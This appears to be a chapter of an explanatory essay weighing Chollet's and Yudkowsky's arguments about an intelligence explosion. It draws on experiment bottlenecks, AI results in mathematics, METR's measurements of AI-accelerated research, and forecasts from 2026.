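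Yudkowsky replied that people vary too little for the comparison to show much. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and it could not have contained much new machinery. Suppose a complex ability needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. Sexual reproduction will bring all ten together in only about one person in 1,000, so natural selection has little chance to favour the combination. Nearly everyone therefore shares the same complex mental machinery, with small differences in how well it runs.

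Traffic and drivers would explain almost all the differences in journey times among cars with engines of 95 to 105 horsepower. That doesn't mean a car with 10 horsepower would do just as well. In Yudkowsky's wider comparison, the cleverest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but this does not show that humans can't reach the Moon.

This greatly weakens Chollet's evidence, but it does not show that a far better mind would achieve far more. Humans differ from chimpanzees in their hands, voices and social lives as well as their brains. A brilliant machine might also face some of the obstacles that held Sidis back, such as needing other people's money, trust and permission.

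Chollet also argued that no individual could build a superhuman AI, because it would take billions of people and their tools. An AI would therefore be no more able than any of us to build something better than itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that this seems to assume that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. Chess and Go programs are counterexamples. He also mentioned Garry Kasparov's win in a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, guided by four chess masters. He suggested that human brains combine badly because speech is a slow connection between them. One game is weak evidence, and building an AI may be more like running a large company than playing chess.

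Barak thought that even a simulated population of average humans would speed up science if it were larger than ours and ran faster. A developer who could not improve the quality of a mind could still run more copies of it.

### How much experience a mind needs, and how long it takes

Chollet also cited feral children as evidence. Yudkowsky answered that humans evolved with other people always around, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them. He added that engineers can find solutions that evolution could not reach by small steps, such as steel frames for skyscrapers and wheels for cars.

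Feral children are good evidence that human intelligence depends on an upbringing, but they do not show how long a machine's upbringing would have to take, or whether each machine would need its own. Yudkowsky noted that each new human has to start from nothing, because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. If it takes 20 years to educate a mathematician, educating 1,000 of them takes a total of 20,000 years of study. A developer who has trained one model can copy its files to make the other 999.

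Yudkowsky's central objection was that even if a mind needs some experience, it may not need a lot, and acquiring it may not slow the mind down much. His example was AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 mastered Go in three days with a simpler design than its predecessor.

AlphaGo Zero needed a great deal of experience, since it played nearly five million games against itself in those three days. Two people playing that many games back to back, at an hour each, would need more than 500 years. The program is therefore strong evidence that a learner can gain a lot of experience quickly, but only weak evidence that it can manage with little. It could play so quickly because a computer can simulate a Go board perfectly with very little computation, and the rules determine who has won.

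Yudkowsky saw no sharp difference between learning Go and learning to reason or do science. He wrote that human civilisation also taught itself, because "we didn't learn from aliens". But people often had to wait to see the results of what they tried. A farmer who wants to know whether a new kind of wheat survives the winter has to wait for spring. Chollet's conclusion that growth must be slow is therefore most plausible where nobody has a good simulator.

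### What waiting does to a fast thinker

We can work out how much waiting matters. Suppose a research project consists of thinking and of waiting for experiments, one after the other. If waiting takes up a share w of the time, and researchers start to think s times faster, then

speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

These are the results for several shares of waiting:

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
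|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 48 | 50 |

When waiting takes 40 per cent of the time, almost all the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed. Thorstad (2024) uses the same arithmetic in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue that an intelligence explosion is unlikely. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can get at most ten times faster. He expects some parts to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power.

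Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who could not do new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that progress might then be about 50 times faster. By the formula, this means that waiting takes up about 2 per cent of AI research. That seems low for a field that depends on long computations, but he expected such researchers to switch to smaller experiments that finished sooner.

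His guess therefore depends on being able to cut the time spent waiting. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 60 are thinking and 40 are waiting for 20 experiments that last two weeks each. If the researchers think 100 times faster, the project takes about 41 weeks. If they also plan well enough to need only five experiments, it takes about 11. If they can then run all five at once, it takes less than three weeks, about 38 times faster than before. A good simulation could reduce the waiting even further.

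Running experiments in parallel or simulating them does not shorten every wait. Experiments must run one after another if each depends on the result of the one before. A trial of whether a drug prevents relapses over two years takes at least two years. A simulation helps only if people know the relevant laws well enough and have enough computing power to run it.

Faster thinking can even lengthen the wait for results. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI teams can now write and debug experiments in hours instead of days, but still need computers, electricity and clean data to test whether an idea works. If researchers have ten times as many ideas and the same computers, the queue for running experiments gets longer.

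### Mathematics, where hardly anyone has to wait

Mathematicians need almost no outside experiments. A program can check a formal proof, so an AI system can test its proofs entirely on a computer. If the environment limits a better mind mainly by making it wait for results, we would expect AI to progress fastest in mathematics.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds.

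In September, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 agents had worked on the problem. If they all ran the whole time, they did about a hundred years of work in less than four days. Yudkowsky's comment about Kasparov's opponents suggests that a group of mathematicians that size would have spent much of its time explaining things to one another.

The result is evidence against the claim that intelligence can grow only at civilisation's usual pace, but it does not show that the agents were independent of civilisation. According to the same article, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if the agents needed no such help, they had learned from centuries of human mathematics, which they then added to in very little time.

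Mathematics also includes choosing which problems are worth solving. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel grants this but replies that they solved a prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the gap matters less in AI research, where companies care less about theory and mainly want to know which changes make training more efficient. His example is the transformer, the design behind most language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, believes people could have invented it two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

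### AI research, where computers set part of the pace

AI research lies somewhere between Go and medicine, because its experiments run on computers but some take a long time. Going by outside estimates, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) says in *gw's Shortform* that a company's largest training runs usually take three to four months. An AI that designed its successor in an afternoon would still have to wait for it to train, unless it found a faster training method or got more chips.

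OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its researchers use AI agents, gives evidence about the rest of the work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Without human help, agents completed an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase may not be entirely due to better agents.

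Agents' uneven abilities also create a bottleneck. Suppose a team spends half its time watching training runs and half writing this kind of code. If agents took over 79 per cent of the first job and 25 per cent of the second, and their failures wasted no time, the team would work about twice as fast. Writing code would then take up nearly four fifths of its remaining time, so perfect monitoring would reduce that time by only about a fifth.

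METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic measuring AI's effect on overall progress. Patel reports that METR found Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration also consists mainly of a doubling in pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already reached it.

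Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that economists who expected a severe shortage of computing power to hold research back were wrong, though a shortage could still matter later. The formula supports both claims. A project can double its speed through faster thinking only if waiting takes less than half its time. A project that spends 40 per cent of its time waiting could therefore double its speed but never triple it.

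O'Shei also mentions informal reports from Anthropic's staff that AI tools have made them twelve times as productive. If they were right and progress only doubled, then waiting, or something with the same effect, took up about 45 per cent of the original time. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, so the staff may well have overestimated, in which case the share could be much smaller.

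The formula assumes that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a more flexible model by Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

In Greenblatt's model, where labour includes the work of AI systems, 100 times as much labour with the same computers makes progress about 13 times as fast. The speedup has no upper limit, but each further gain needs more labour than the last. The main disagreement about bottlenecks is whether this model or the formula with a limit is closer to the truth. Greenblatt's is better if clever researchers can always learn more from the experiments they have, while the formula with a limit is better if some questions can't be answered until a particular run finishes.

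Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model to question how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy them more computing power. In the model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by only 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress. After allowing for the extra computers, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's figure of 80 per cent.

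A survey at OpenAI also suggests that coding agents fall well short of doubling the speed of research. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. If that is the most they would give up, Greenblatt's model implies that the agents speed up research by between 17 and 32 per cent. This is a rough estimate based on a hypothetical question at a different company.

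nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that was still active in late 2026, offers an explanation of the doubling that involves no help from AI. On a public index that combines many tests, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length. Nobody credited AI agents with that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025. The same kind of training may simply have reached Anthropic later. METR had access to much more than this index, but O'Shei notes that it had to leave most of the evidence it found most informative out of its public report, so outsiders cannot easily decide between the two explanations.

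### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published another measure of progress, how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code. A language model learns to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training. Its loss is the log loss that we used to score rules for predicting coin flips, averaged over text that the model has not seen. A lower loss means that the model has found more of the regularity in the text.

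Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This is a problem for Chollet's claim of steady progress, but it does not show that better minds caused the acceleration. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the pace should slow again.

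According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two broader indices of ability showed no similar acceleration. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss also does not measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, including how to solve science problems and write code. A sevenfold change in one measure therefore does not mean that the growth of intelligence has changed sevenfold.

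### Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Even a large speed-up could be a one-time gain, because intelligence keeps rising only if each improvement helps enough with the next. Suppose it takes a year to build an AI that doubles the speed of research. If each further doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

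Chollet's evidence for slow growth was that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace even though it keeps producing better tools for scientists. Barak thought that these tools had made science accelerate. Yudkowsky broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent decades but blamed human institutions for the steady pace. He added that the world economy has grown exponentially, although Chollet had said that no complex system does. But exponential growth can be slow, and an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double.

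Economists have found a good deal of evidence that discoveries get harder. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, describes Paul Romer's model, in which economic growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Data from post-war America contradict the model, because research has expanded while productivity growth has slowed since the 1950s and 1960s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion dollars of research, in today's money, led to more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling until 2014 only because the industry put far more money and people into research that had become 18 times less productive.

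Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because good ideas become harder to find no matter who is looking. He also notes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But whether growth is linear depends on the scale. A lead of 400 points in a chess rating corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by almost 80 per cent a year. Chollet's claim that progress is linear has the same weakness, because it also depends on how we measure progress.

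The philosopher David Chalmers argued that better designers build proportionately better systems. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, which an average person would not have done. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of a field shows nothing about later stages, when the easy discoveries have already been made. This objection is fair, and it also applies to 2026, because one year of faster progress does not show that the acceleration will continue.

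However, the claim Thorstad disputes is that growth will continue until machines exceed humans by as much as humans exceed mice. He allows that diminishing returns may not stop research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". That could be enough for AI to overtake the best human experts. Growth could also be fast despite a bottleneck. If every new generation of AI needed a four-month training run and doubled the speed of research, that speed would still double three times a year.

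### Two forecasts from November 2026

Patel changed his mind about this in the autumn of 2026. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months. He expected it to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030. His forecast depends on AI research being enough like mathematics, with many well-defined problems and quick ways to check the answers. It also assumes that once AI research speeds up, AI will soon catch up with experts in other fields.

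In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 per cent. The two agreed that their difference was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

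The results in mathematics are compatible with Erdil's view, because full automation includes work that computers can neither simulate nor check. They are harder to reconcile with Chollet's view that civilisation would develop superhuman AI "over centuries". Even Erdil's median forecast for full automation is only 23 years after Chollet's essay.

Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. A program can practise video games quickly, as it can Go, and find out at once whether it has won. Cloth is much harder to simulate, and a robot practising on real shirts can't make them fall any faster.
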